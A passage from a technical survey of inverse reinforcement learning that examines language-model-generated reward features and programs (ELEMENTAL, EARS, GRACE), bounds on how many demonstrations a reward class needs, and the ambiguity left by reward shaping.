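where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. This is Ziebart and colleagues' matching rule with two normalizations. It is approximate because a partly trained policy stands in for the exact maximum-entropy distribution over paths.

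After five such updates, the model receives the feature averages of the expert and the learner, the weights and the episode lengths, and it rewrites the features. For the Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot that should run as fast as possible, the first round looked like this:

| Feature | Expert | Learner | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed, divided by 10 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
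| Uprightness | 0.94 | 0.99 | −0.107 |
| Facing the right way | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.201 |

The learner ran more slowly and more upright than the expert, so matching the expert meant giving uprightness a negative weight. This weight doesn't mean that the expert wanted to fall over. The learner's episodes ended after 691 of 1,000 steps on average.

In its revision, the model stopped dividing the speed by 10, rescaled the other two features and added the absolute value of the sideways speed. The learner's forward speed then rose from 4.0 to 5.04, compared with 5.67 for the expert, and its episodes lasted 932 steps. The weight on uprightness was now +0.253. Of these changes, only the absolute value adds something that a weighted sum of the old features could not express. Rescaling still matters because each update distributes a fixed amount of change in proportion to the gaps, so multiplying a feature's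 values by 10 widens its gap and gives it a larger share.

### What the 42.3% and 41.3% measure

Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine tasks in IsaacGym, a robot simulator, using five demonstrations per task from trained policies. The main baseline was Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward without seeing any demonstrations. The table gives the best result of three runs, and higher scores are better.

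| Task | IRL on raw state | Eureka | ELEMENTAL | ELEMENTAL, no revision | ELEMENTAL, no pictures | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 28.15 | 215.91 | 233.92 | 114.66 | 178.68 | 260.14 |
| BallBalance | 162.06 | 454.18 | 464.40 | 153.52 | 304.58 | 461.90 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 | −0.93 | −1.01 | −0.27 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
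| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 | 5.05 | 8.16 | 7.00 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 | 3.65 | 4.49 | 5.07 |
| Anymal | −2.22 | −4.24 | −0.83 | −1.71 | −1.41 | −0.03 |
| AllegroHand | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 | 0.02 | 18.52 | 23.70 |
| ShadowHand | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The reported gain of 42.3% in task success is the unweighted average of the percentage changes from Eureka to ELEMENTAL on nine tasks. The changes range from −36% on Quadcopter to +107% on AllegroHand, with a median of 24%. On ShadowHand, Eureka never produced a reward that ran, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a gain of 100%. Without that task, the average is 35%.

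ELEMENTAL had five demonstrations per task that Eureka lacked, and it took 168 minutes on average, compared with Eureka's 68. The comparison between them therefore shows that demonstrations plus language-model features beat language-model rewards alone, a useful but not very surprising result. The comparison with IRL on the raw state is better evidence about the features, because both methods had the demonstrations. ELEMENTAL beat raw-state IRL on all nine tasks, usually by a lot.

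Revising the features was essential on FrankaCabinet and the two robot hands, where scores fell to almost zero without it. The evidence that the demonstration pictures helped is less clear. They were necessary on FrankaCabinet, but when Chen and colleagues replaced them with pictures of random behavior, ELEMENTAL still scored 20.75 on AllegroHand and 2.33 on ShadowHand, and it did better than the full method on Cartpole.

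The 41.3% gain in generalization is again an average of percentage changes between best-of-three results, this time across four versions of the Ant task: the original, one with the state variables in reverse order, one with lighter gravity, and one where the ant has to run backward. Without the original task, the average gain is 47%.

### Preferences over imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that sets the weights from preferences instead of demonstrations and never runs the environment. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. In a scripted conversation, they list objectives, drop those that cannot be measured from the available observations, and write a feature for each of the rest. They also estimate the range of each feature's total over an episode.

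EARS then makes up trajectories by drawing a random total for each feature from its range. In a pandemic simulation, a question might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. Because the reward is linear, a question needs only these totals.

To pick a good question, EARS computes the smallest and largest values of w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) over every set of weights w consistent with the answers so far, where Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the two lists of totals. If these are −3 and 5, some of the remaining sets of weights rank the first trajectory higher and others the second, so the answer will rule some of them out. If they are 1 and 10, all of them rank the trajectories the same way and the question is useless. The two trajectories differ in at most two features, which should make the questions easier to answer.

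Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with two true rewards for each. They scored each learned reward by its rank correlation τ with the true reward. Apart from ties, the learned reward puts a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of trajectory pairs in the same order as the true reward. In these tests, a language model answered the preference questions using a written description of what the stakeholder wanted. In the insulin task that prioritized the patient's health, asking a model to write the reward directly from a realistic description gave τ = 0.27, or 63.5% of pairs in the right order. With the same description, EARS reached 0.85, or 92.5%.

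A far more detailed description, generated from the true reward's code, did not help direct prompting on that task (τ = 0.21). But EARS did worse than direct prompting on one traffic reward, with a correlation of about zero compared with 0.27.

In a separate test, EARS used the raw observations instead of the features from the conversation, and τ fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. The preferences came from a simulated judge that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had fitted to the same trajectories they used for scoring. This probably raises the scores, but it applied to both versions. No people have answered the questions yet, and some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, which could confuse respondents.

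### The limits of setting only the weights

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) illustrates why a language model's features may be better than its complete reward. A language model wrote a reward for a simulated walking robot and picked the right three quantities: forward speed, uprightness and torso height. But it added the terms, so a robot that stood still at the right height received half the available reward. The benchmark's own reward multiplies its terms, which prevents this.

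Learning the weights could make posture less valuable, but it could not make posture valuable only while the robot is walking. As in the objectworld, that requires a feature that is a product, here of posture and walking. ELEMENTAL's model can write such a feature if it identifies the need for one. A model that writes the whole reward can use products, thresholds and conditions anywhere in it.

### GRACE

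*Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes the usual way to obtain a reward program: a language model receives a written goal and some information about the environment, and returns code. GRACE, by Sapora and colleagues, works mainly from demonstrations instead, which makes it an IRL method. It goes through the following steps:

1. The model sees some of the expert's trajectories and writes an initial set of programs. Each program takes a state and returns a number.
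2. A fitness function scores every program on expert states and on negative examples, which initially come from random behavior.
3. The algorithm picks a program, favoring fitter ones, and sends the model its code together with states that it scored wrongly and the scores it gave them. The model writes a corrected version.
4. The fittest programs survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for up to 100 generations.
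5. If necessary, the algorithm briefly trains a policy on the best program, adds the policy's trajectories to the negative examples and returns to step 2.

The fitness function is the objective of adversarial IRL,

fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over negative states,

where D is the estimated probability that a state came from the expert. A program that gives D = 0.9 for every expert state and 0.1 for every negative one has a fitness of −0.21, while one that cannot tell them apart has −1.39. The chance of picking a program is proportional to exp(fitness), so the better program is about 3.2 times as likely to produce the next mutation. Evolution replaces gradient descent here because there is no useful way to take the derivative of a piece of code with respect to its text.

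In one example, the agent must reach an object in a grid world. An early program gave the full reward of 100 whenever the agent was within one step of the object or the object had disappeared from view. After many generations, the program gave 100 only if the object was directly in front of the agent, and otherwise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance to the object.

Step 5 adds negative examples containing mistakes that random behavior would never produce, because a policy trained on a flawed reward tends to exploit the reward's loopholes. But as the policy improves, some of its behavior becomes as good as the expert's and is still treated as negative. In their MuJoCo tests, Sapora and colleagues updated the reward only if its fitness on the policy's new trajectories was low.

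### Results on grids, robots and a phone

BabyAI is a set of grid worlds with instructions such as "open the red door". GRACE used 8 demonstrations per level, while GAIL used 2,000. The table shows success rates on some of the 20 levels and for a single reward that had to cover many tasks. Sapora and colleagues designed the three new levels themselves.

| Level | Trained on true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
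|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenTwoDoors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks, one reward | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Agents trained on GRACE's programs sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, because the true reward arrives only at the end, while the programs also reward progress. On OpenTwoDoors, however, the language model wrote a correct program that did not reward progress, and the agent got stuck. Sapora and colleagues had to ask the model for a reward that rises steadily along the expert's path.

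On held-out trajectories, GRACE's rewards separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on every level. This is limited evidence that the rewards are correct, because the negative trajectories came from an untrained agent. For SortColors, some programs rewarded the agent for picking up and dropping both balls, regardless of where it dropped them. An untrained agent rarely gets far enough in the task to expose this mistake.

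MuJoCo is a standard set of simulated robots. The program's input in these tasks is a list of unnamed numbers. Sapora and colleagues used ten rounds of new negative examples, and the table shows average returns. GRACE made about 2,000 calls to the language model per task, the number needed for 20 new programs in each of 100 generations.

| Robot | Trained on true reward | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | AIRL, 200 demonstrations | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder |
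|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,056 | 2,028 | 2,143 | 2,106 |
| Walker | 2,675 | 1,982 | 2,108 | 2,072 | 2,229 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,521 | 4,308 | 5,707 | 6,085 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 6,521 | 6,512 | 5,809 | 5,921 |

GRACE was competitive on the first three robots, although its Walker results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations near 600. On the Humanoid, it did worse than both adversarial methods. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the model had trouble reasoning about such long lists of numbers.

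The phone test used recordings of people operating Android's Clock app, with 12 demonstrations of setting a timer and 8 each of starting and pausing a stopwatch. The program reads the structured description of the screen, not its pixels. One printed program gives 0.2 for opening the Timer tab, up to 0.7 more for typing correct digits, and 100 once the digits match the requested time, even if the timer hasn't started. The rewards again reached perfect accuracy, but most of the roughly 800 negative trajectories came from other apps, such as Calculator, and are easy to tell apart from a finished timer. Sapora and colleagues also trained agents on these rewards in AndroidWorld, an interactive phone simulator.

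### How much the designer still chooses

Sapora and colleagues describe GRACE as needing no manual domain knowledge. Nobody writes a list of features for it, and on MuJoCo the language model gets very little help. The Hopper program printed in the paper adds up simple functions of nine numbered inputs and gives its largest bonus to positive values of input 5, which is forward speed in the standard Hopper environment. The search found this variable without being given its name.

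The other two domains give the model much more information. In BabyAI, the model receives each cell as an object type, a color and an extra property such as whether a door is locked, so the encoding already divides the world into keys, doors and balls. The Android screen description labels every button. In both domains the model also sees the agent's instruction, such as "set a timer 6 hours from now", which describes the task.

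ELEMENTAL and ALGAE depend on the designer in a similar way. ELEMENTAL's prompt includes the code that produces the observations. ALGAE's prompt for the legged robot lists four kinds of measurement and requires a feature that the model can compute from them "(and no other information)".

These inputs affect how well the code works. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a robot hand rotates objects by touch, and the environment has more than 70 variables, compared with about 10 in Eureka's examples. Models often wrote faulty code until the prompt listed every variable's name and type. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses a separate model call to match each entry of the state to a name. *PROF* (2025), which ranks and refines reward programs for imitation from recorded data, also starts from a description of the environment.

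When a language model writes the reward program, the designer no longer has to decide which combinations of variables matter, which FIRL and BNP-FIRL had to search for. The designer still has to choose the variables themselves. This is easy in simulation, because the simulator already stores the position of every object. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that in the real world such variables are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable. Sapora and colleagues suggest letting reward programs call pretrained image recognizers, or combining code with a small neural network, but they have not tested either idea.

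### Whether the model already knows the benchmark

A model that has read a benchmark's source code could recall its reward instead of inferring it. IsaacGym became public before GPT-4o's training data ended, so Chen and colleagues used the altered Ant tasks to check for this. These are the averages over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Ant task | Eureka | ELEMENTAL |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.44 ± 2.45 | 6.80 ± 1.17 |
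| State variables reversed | 4.11 ± 2.07 | 7.40 ± 0.98 |
| Lighter gravity | 2.94 ± 2.53 | 4.35 ± 1.20 |
| Running backward | 3.51 ± 3.03 | 7.41 ± 1.25 |

Chen and colleagues interpret Eureka's decline as a sign that GPT-4o may have memorized the original rewards, but the averages provide little support for that. Reversing the variables barely affected Eureka, and lighter gravity lowered both methods' scores by about a third. The methods clearly differed only on running backward, where ELEMENTAL had demonstrations of the new task.

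They also argue that ELEMENTAL is less exposed to recall because it asks the model only for features, which IsaacGym does not publish. But IsaacGym's published Humanoid reward has terms for staying upright and facing the target, two of the three features the model proposed in its first round. Recall could therefore help ELEMENTAL choose its features, though not its weights.

The three new BabyAI levels are the best test of whether GRACE's language model benefited from familiarity with the levels, since no public code for them existed. Two of them are uninformative because even the true reward produced almost no success. On the third, OpenMatchingDoor, the true reward led to a success rate of 0.79 and GRACE's to 0.35. On the 17 public levels, GRACE was never more than 0.08 behind. Familiarity would explain the larger gap on OpenMatchingDoor, but this is only one level, and it may also be harder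 to describe in code.

One BabyAI run gives some evidence that the model was not relying purely on recall of the public code. The first program had the wrong number for the color yellow, and the model corrected it in a later version after seeing which states the program got wrong. A model copying the public code would more likely have had the right number from the start.

### When a variable is missing

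A program cannot use a quantity that its input does not contain. If a driving simulator leaves out the positions of police cars, a language model may well predict that the driver slows down for the police, but the program it writes has no data from which to compute that feature.

The methods differ in whether they would detect an error. After the first round, ELEMENTAL gives its language model mostly averages of the features the model has already written. In the objectworld example, these averages would not reveal a problem, because the expert and the learner have identical averages for f₁ and f₂ despite very different rewards. ALGAE and GRACE give the model actual states, from which it could infer that the expert stays near both colors or neither.

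If the state omits something that matters, the expert's states and the learner's may look identical. For states that appear equally often in both sets, no code can achieve a fitness in GRACE above log ½ + log ½ = −1.39. More generations would not help, and the model might start to rely on an accidental difference between the two sets.

Before asking any preference questions, EARS drops objectives that it cannot measure. If loneliness during a lockdown is not among the observations, it never becomes a feature, and preference questions about the other features cannot add it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* recommends splitting such an objective into measurable parts or, if the measurement is unavailable during training, substituting an observable cause. The strictness of the lockdown could stand in for loneliness. This works as long as stricter rules make people lonelier, but if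 the government later lets people living alone visit another household, the same strictness will cause less loneliness and the reward will not reflect the change.

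## How many demonstrations a more flexible reward needs

A flexible reward function can fit a handful of demonstrations in many ways, but the theory only partly supports the conclusion that it needs more of them. The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the size of the weights and on how many clearly different rewards a method can represent, but surprisingly little on the number of features.

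### The original bound

Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging over m demonstrations. They proved that the learner comes within ε of the expert's performance, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ),

where k is the number of features. They assume that each feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute weights sum to at most 1, so no reward is larger than 1 in size. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible discounted total is 10. Allowing a loss of ε = 1, a tenth of that, and setting δ = 0.05 turns the formula into 200k · log(40k). That is about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and 166,000 for 100.

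Their own experiments needed far fewer demonstrations than the formula gives. For the grid with 64 blocks, the formula gives about 100,000 at the same relative accuracy, but the learned policies approached the expert's performance after only a few. For the fifteen features of the highway simulator, it gives about 19,000, but the algorithm learned each driving style from one two-minute recording. A recording of 1,200 time steps contains many separate encounters with traffic, so it provides more information than one short demonstration, but not nearly as much as 19,000.

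The bound is loose because the proof allows for every feature estimate being wrong by the maximum amount at once. To keep the combined (Euclidean) error below ε/2, it requires each single error to be below ε/(2√k). Shrinking an error by a factor of √k takes k times as many demonstrations, so the bound includes a factor of k.

### Why a large library of features is affordable

That step is unnecessary, because the absolute weights sum to at most 1. The error in a policy's value then cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature:

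|w · (μ̂ − μ)| ≤ (|w₁| + … + |wₖ|) · max |μ̂ᵢ − μᵢ|.

Suppose each estimate is within ε/2 of the expert's true feature expectation. The expert's own policy then matches the estimates to within ε/2, so the learner can find a policy that does too, and the two errors add up to at most ε. This requires only

m ≥ 2 log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))².

In 2007, Syed and Schapire proved a bound of this kind in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. They treat learning as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make the apprentice perform worst relative to the expert. After each round, the opponent shifts weight toward the features on which the apprentice trails the expert. They divide ε among several sources of error, which makes the number of demonstrations in their guarantee at least 9 times larger than in the formula above. They believed that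 the logarithmic bound also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If so, the improvement comes from the analysis rather than the game.

The table uses the same γ, ε and δ as before. The last row covers every conjunction that 128 atomic features allow, as in the four-color objectworld.

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Each feature to within ε/2 | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 10,800 |
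| 100 | 166,000 | 1,700 | 14,900 |
| 3¹²⁸, about 10⁶¹ | 3 × 10⁶⁵ | 28,900 | 260,000 |

Under the logarithmic bound, 10⁶¹ conjunctions need about a sixth as many demonstrations as 100 features need under the original bound. The logarithmic bound covers all the conjunctions at once, so it still holds if an algorithm picks its features after seeing the data.

The size of the weights is a more serious limit. If the absolute weights sum to B instead of 1, every estimate has to be B times as accurate, which takes B² times as many demonstrations. The objectworld reward, written as "1 if near both, −2 if near color 1 only", has B = 3 and needs 9 times as many. In the binary world, 252 color patterns have a reward of 1 or −1. Giving each pattern its own conjunction makes B = 252, which takes about 64,000 times as many demonstrations. A library of conjunctions therefore needs relatively few demonstrations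 if a few conjunctions describe the reward, but a very large number if it takes hundreds.

The larger difficulty is computation. A computer checking a billion conjunctions per second would need more than 10⁴⁴ years to go through the list. FIRL and BNP-FIRL therefore examine only a tiny part of it. If the search misses a feature on which the learner and the expert differ, the guarantee no longer covers rewards that depend on that feature.

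### What replaces the number of features

A kernel can correspond to infinitely many features, so k is useless as a measure of its flexibility. The Gaussian process prior already contains a better one. Let B² = uᵀK⁻¹u, the quantity that GPIRL's prior penalizes, and let β be the kernel's overall scale. If the kernel is fixed in advance, the variance of an average gives an expected error of at most B√β / ((1 − γ)√m) in the value of any reward of that size. To bring this below ε/2, it is enough to have

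m ≥ 4B²β / (ε(1 − γ))².

For two states with a kernel similarity of 0.9 and β = 1, B² is 1.05 if both rewards are 1, and the formula gives about 420 demonstrations. If the rewards are 1 and −1, B² is 20 and the formula gives 8,000. A reward that changes sharply between similar states therefore needs more demonstrations, even if few inducing points describe it. This calculation does not cover learning the kernel, which GPIRL does from the same demonstrations.

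The same reasoning explains much of the slack in the bound for the 64-block grid. Only one of the 64 indicators is 1 at any moment, so their errors cannot all be large together. If the weights have length at most 1, about 400 demonstrations are enough on average.

For other kinds of reward function, a common approach is to count the possible rewards. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study single-step tasks such as answering a question. The learner sees one correct answer to each question and never finds out whether its own answers were right. The true reward belongs to a known list of |R| candidates, each of which starts with a weight of 1. For every question, the learner does the following:

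1. Give the answer that is correct under the candidates with the largest total weight.
2. Look at the demonstrated answer and drop every candidate under which it is wrong.
3. Double the weight of each remaining candidate under which the learner's own answer was wrong.

The total weight never rises, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight. The true reward always stays on the list, and its weight doubles with each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes. A majority vote among the surviving candidates can make 511 mistakes.

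Joshi and colleagues apply this count to neural networks. N parameters of 32 bits each allow at most 2³²ᴺ different rewards, so the logarithm is 32N. For a network with 3,000 parameters, about the smallest that guided cost learning used, the logarithm is 96,000. An error rate of 10% would then take up to 960,000 demonstrations, even in the single-step setting. With guided cost learning, a real robot learned to pour using 25 to 30 demonstrations. Counting parameters therefore explains very little about why neural network rewards work. Their success must depend on the penalties, the choice of inputs and the similarity between training and test conditions.

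A covering number is a finer count. It is the fewest rewards needed for every reward in the class to lie within a distance κ of one of them. For k feature weights between −1 and 1, (k/κ)ᵏ rewards are enough. The logarithm of that number is k log(k/κ), which is about 46 for 10 features and κ = 0.1. A network with many parameters can still have a modest covering number if most settings of those parameters produce nearly the same reward.

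Recent theory uses covering numbers for tasks with many steps. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), the error from learning the reward depends on the covering number of the reward class and on how much the total reward varies between runs. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives separate requirements for expert data and for interaction with the environment. These requirements are implicit because the covering numbers in them depend on the amount of data, so they do not give a figure like 12,000.

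### Imperfect demonstrators

The quality of the demonstrations can matter more than the size of the reward class. Let Δ be the amount by which the demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. In the single-step setting, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to

( log|R| + log(1/δ) ) × ( 1/ε + Δ/ε² ).

For ε = 0.01, the second factor is 100 if the demonstrator is perfect and 5,100 if Δ is 0.5.

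Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, proved that a learner who gives one answer cannot avoid the Δ/ε² term in general. Suppose one of two answers is right and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. To do as well as the demonstrator, the learner has to detect a bias of two percentage points, which takes thousands of observations. A learner who may give two answers and is scored on the better one can give both. They also showed that this freedom removes the Δ/ε² term for any reward class. It helps with computer programs that someone can test before use, but not with driving, because a car can take only one route.

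The learning rule matters too. Joshi and colleagues proved that choosing the reward with the highest likelihood can fail even when every demonstration is correct. Suppose eleven answers are right under the true reward and ten under a rival reward, with only one answer in common, and the demonstrator always gives that one. If the model assumes an even choice among right answers, the shared answer has probability 1/11 under the true reward and 1/10 under the rival. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the rival reward however many demonstrations there are, and a learner who picks evenly from the rival's ten answers is right one time in ten. The maximum-entropy model similarly treats paths with equal total reward as equally likely.

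Several imperfect demonstrators can be informative if they visit different places. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short by no more than a declared amount. They proved that a new demonstrator is certain to rule out further rewards if

declared shortfall < (share of time in new state-action pairs) / (number of pairs already visited).

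If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time elsewhere, the shortfall has to be below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs sum to 1. The guarantees depend on what the demonstrations cover and don't include a required number of demonstrations.

### Large state spaces

The bounds so far concern how well the learner performs. Finding all the rewards that explain the expert can take far more data. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that the number of expert observations needed for this grows with the number of states, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features.

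*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, gives a simple example. The agent makes one choice between two actions, and the only feature is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second. If the expert picks the first action in every state, any weight from 0 to 1 explains it. If the expert picks the second action in just one state, only a weight of 0 explains it. To tell these two experts apart, the learner has to observe the expert in every state, which is infeasible for a robot arm with 100 million states.

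Lazzati and colleagues therefore ask how much the expert would lose under a proposed reward:

loss under r = (best possible total under r) − (expert's total under r).

With 1,000 equally common states and a weight of 1, the expert who deviates in a single state loses only 0.001. A method that tolerates small losses does not need to find that state.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, estimates the two terms separately. It explores the environment to estimate the best possible total, and uses the demonstrations to estimate the expert's. For d features and tasks of H steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it needs

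- H³d log(1/δ) / ε² demonstrations
- H⁵d (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² episodes of exploration

Neither number depends on how many states there are. Doubling the task length multiplies the first number by 8 and the second by 32.

CATY-IRL only checks proposed rewards. A reward of zero everywhere passes perfectly, since no behaviour can do worse than another under it. Lazzati and colleagues later extended the method to imperfect experts at the same rates, and gave two conditions for using it in other types of environment. Exploration must make it possible to estimate the best achievable total for any reward, and a reasonable number of demonstrations must be enough to estimate the expert's total under every candidate reward at once. A more flexible reward class makes the second condition harder to meet.

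### Demonstrations, interaction and computation

A method that needs few demonstrations may still need a known model of the environment or many trials in it. Abbeel and Ng's bound covers only the number of demonstrations, because it assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and can compute the best policy for any reward. GPIRL and BNP-FIRL make the same assumption. Guided cost learning and AIRL do not, and have to run the robot or simulator throughout training.

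Using only recorded data avoids this interaction but makes errors in the data more damaging. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the error of the recovered reward by two terms, one for estimating the expert's policy and one for estimating Q values. The policy term is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99, and by other factors that grow when the data cover the relevant situations poorly.

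The amount of computation depends on the number of planning problems and on how hard it is to find the best reward. With k features, Syed and Schapire's algorithm solves a number of planning problems proportional to log k, while Abbeel and Ng's solves a number proportional to k log k. Going from 10 features to 100 doubles the number for Syed and Schapire's algorithm and multiplies it by 20 for Abbeel and Ng's.

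Finding the best reward becomes much harder once the problem is no longer convex. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution, and an algorithm that keeps improving cannot get stuck somewhere worse. A simple non-convex example is a tiny network whose reward is a · b · f, where f is a feature and the right reward is f itself. Setting a and b both to 1 is perfect, and so is setting both to −1. But the average of these solutions sets both to 0, where the reward is zero everywhere and the gradient is zero too. The statistical bounds assume that the algorithm finds a suitable reward or policy, so they may not apply to what gradient descent on a large network returns.

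### Demonstrations used in published experiments

| Method | Task | Demonstrations | Result | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng (linear) | Grid, 64 features | A few | Approached the expert | Transition probabilities |
| MMPBoost | Rough terrain | 301 short examples | Beat hand-tuned costs | Engineers' feature maps |
| BNP-FIRL | Highway | 200 steps of driving | Better than FIRL | Transition probabilities, 31 atomic features |
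| GPIRL | Objectworld, two colors | 16 paths of 8 steps | As good as the true reward | Transition probabilities |
| Deep maximum-entropy IRL | Objectworld | More than GPIRL | Matched GPIRL | Transition probabilities |
| Guided cost learning | Pouring with a real arm | 25 to 30 | 84.7% success | Trial runs on the robot |
| AIRL, unrestricted reward | HalfCheetah | 50 | Matched the expert | Simulator |
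| Bayesian REX | Five Atari games | 12 | Beat the best demonstration | Rankings, game play |
| ELEMENTAL | Nine simulated robot tasks | 5 per task | Beat IRL on the raw state | Simulator, language model |
| GRACE | BabyAI, GoToRedBall | 8 | 100% success | Object descriptions, language model |

These numbers cannot be used to rank the methods, because demonstrations differ in length. GPIRL's sixteen paths contain 128 actions in total, about a ninth as many as one two-minute drive in the highway simulator. The experts also differ, from people to trained policies, and so do the standards of success. Some rows come from learning curves, while others give only the number of demonstrations used, which may be more than the method needed.

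Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. On most BabyAI levels, GRACE did better with 8 demonstrations than GAIL did with 2,000. On the objectworld, GPIRL needed 16 paths, while the linear methods still fell short with 128. More data cannot correct a reward that is too rigid, so a flexible method can need fewer demonstrations than a linear one to reach the same performance.

### What prior knowledge puts in their place

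Prior knowledge can replace demonstrations entirely. Syed and Schapire's algorithm runs without an expert if the designer specifies whether more of each feature is good or bad. It returns the policy that does best under the least favorable weights. This policy is safe but may be far from what an expert would do.

The doubling argument for single-step tasks also shows how partial knowledge of the reward affects the number of mistakes. Suppose the candidates start with weights that may be unequal but sum to 1, and the true reward starts with weight p. Its weight doubles with each mistake and cannot exceed 1, so the learner makes at most log₂(1/p) mistakes. If 1,024 candidates start with equal weights, the limit is 10. If a language model's suggestions give the true reward a weight of ¼, the limit is 2. If they give it a weight of one in a million, the limit is 19. If they leave it out, its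 starting weight is 0 and there is no limit.

Pre-training reduces the number of parameters that must be learned from demonstrations. Bayesian REX learns only 64 weights on top of its frozen network. At 32 bits each, that is 2,048 bits, compared with 96,000 bits for the small robot network. But the frozen network must first be trained on other data.

Language models have reduced the number of demonstrations per task to five or eight. But ELEMENTAL and GRACE need extra computation, and they rely on unstated assumptions from the model's training text that may not hold for an expert who behaves unusually.

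A designer who wants to avoid such assumptions might start with a uniform prior, which treats every reward as equally likely. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that this prior still favors some behaviors over others, and constructs priors that do not. Suppose a driver can reach one parking space by turning left and two by turning right. If the rewards of the three spaces are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best space is on the right two times out of three, so the prior favors turning right before the first demonstration.

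## Rewards that fit the demonstrations with the wrong features

Some rewards predict the same behavior in the training environment but different behavior elsewhere, and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish them. A more flexible class of rewards contains more such rewards.

### What perfect knowledge of the behavior leaves open

Suppose a driver who follows the maximum-entropy model turns left at a junction 80 percent of the time and right 20 percent. Let a be the reward for the left turn itself and b the reward one step later, on the road it leads to. Everything on the right is worth 0. In this model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in total discounted reward, so

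a + γb = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.

With γ = 0.9, a = 1.39 and b = 0 fit the demonstrations perfectly by rewarding the left turn, but a = 0 and b = 1.54 fit them just as well by rewarding the road. If a new layout connects that road to the right turn instead, the first reward still favors turning left, while the second favors turning right.

Economists face the same problem when they predict the effects of an untried policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, with little variation over time, so past behavior does not directly show how people would respond to a lower tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a study that estimated car owners' preferences and used them to predict the response. Other preferences that fit the past behavior equally well could lead to a different prediction.

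The two driving rewards differ by a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the kind that adversarial IRL is meant to capture with a separate network. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any change to the reward other than shaping and rescaling may alter the optimal policy in some environment.

Cao and colleagues proved that for a maximum-entropy expert, shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. If π is the expert's exact policy, the rewards that produce it are

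R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v can be any function of the state. A grid of 32 by 32 cells with five actions has 5,120 rewards to determine. The policy supplies only four independent numbers per cell, because the five probabilities must sum to 1. That leaves 1,024 numbers free, one for each cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and adds that the reward can also change freely wherever the expert never goes.

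Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of given features removes some of this ambiguity. If two such sums both fit the expert, their difference must be a shaping term that is also a weighted sum of those features. Adding features can increase the ambiguity but never reduce it. Three features may allow no shaping terms, while a separate feature for every state and action allows all of them.

### When a second expert helps

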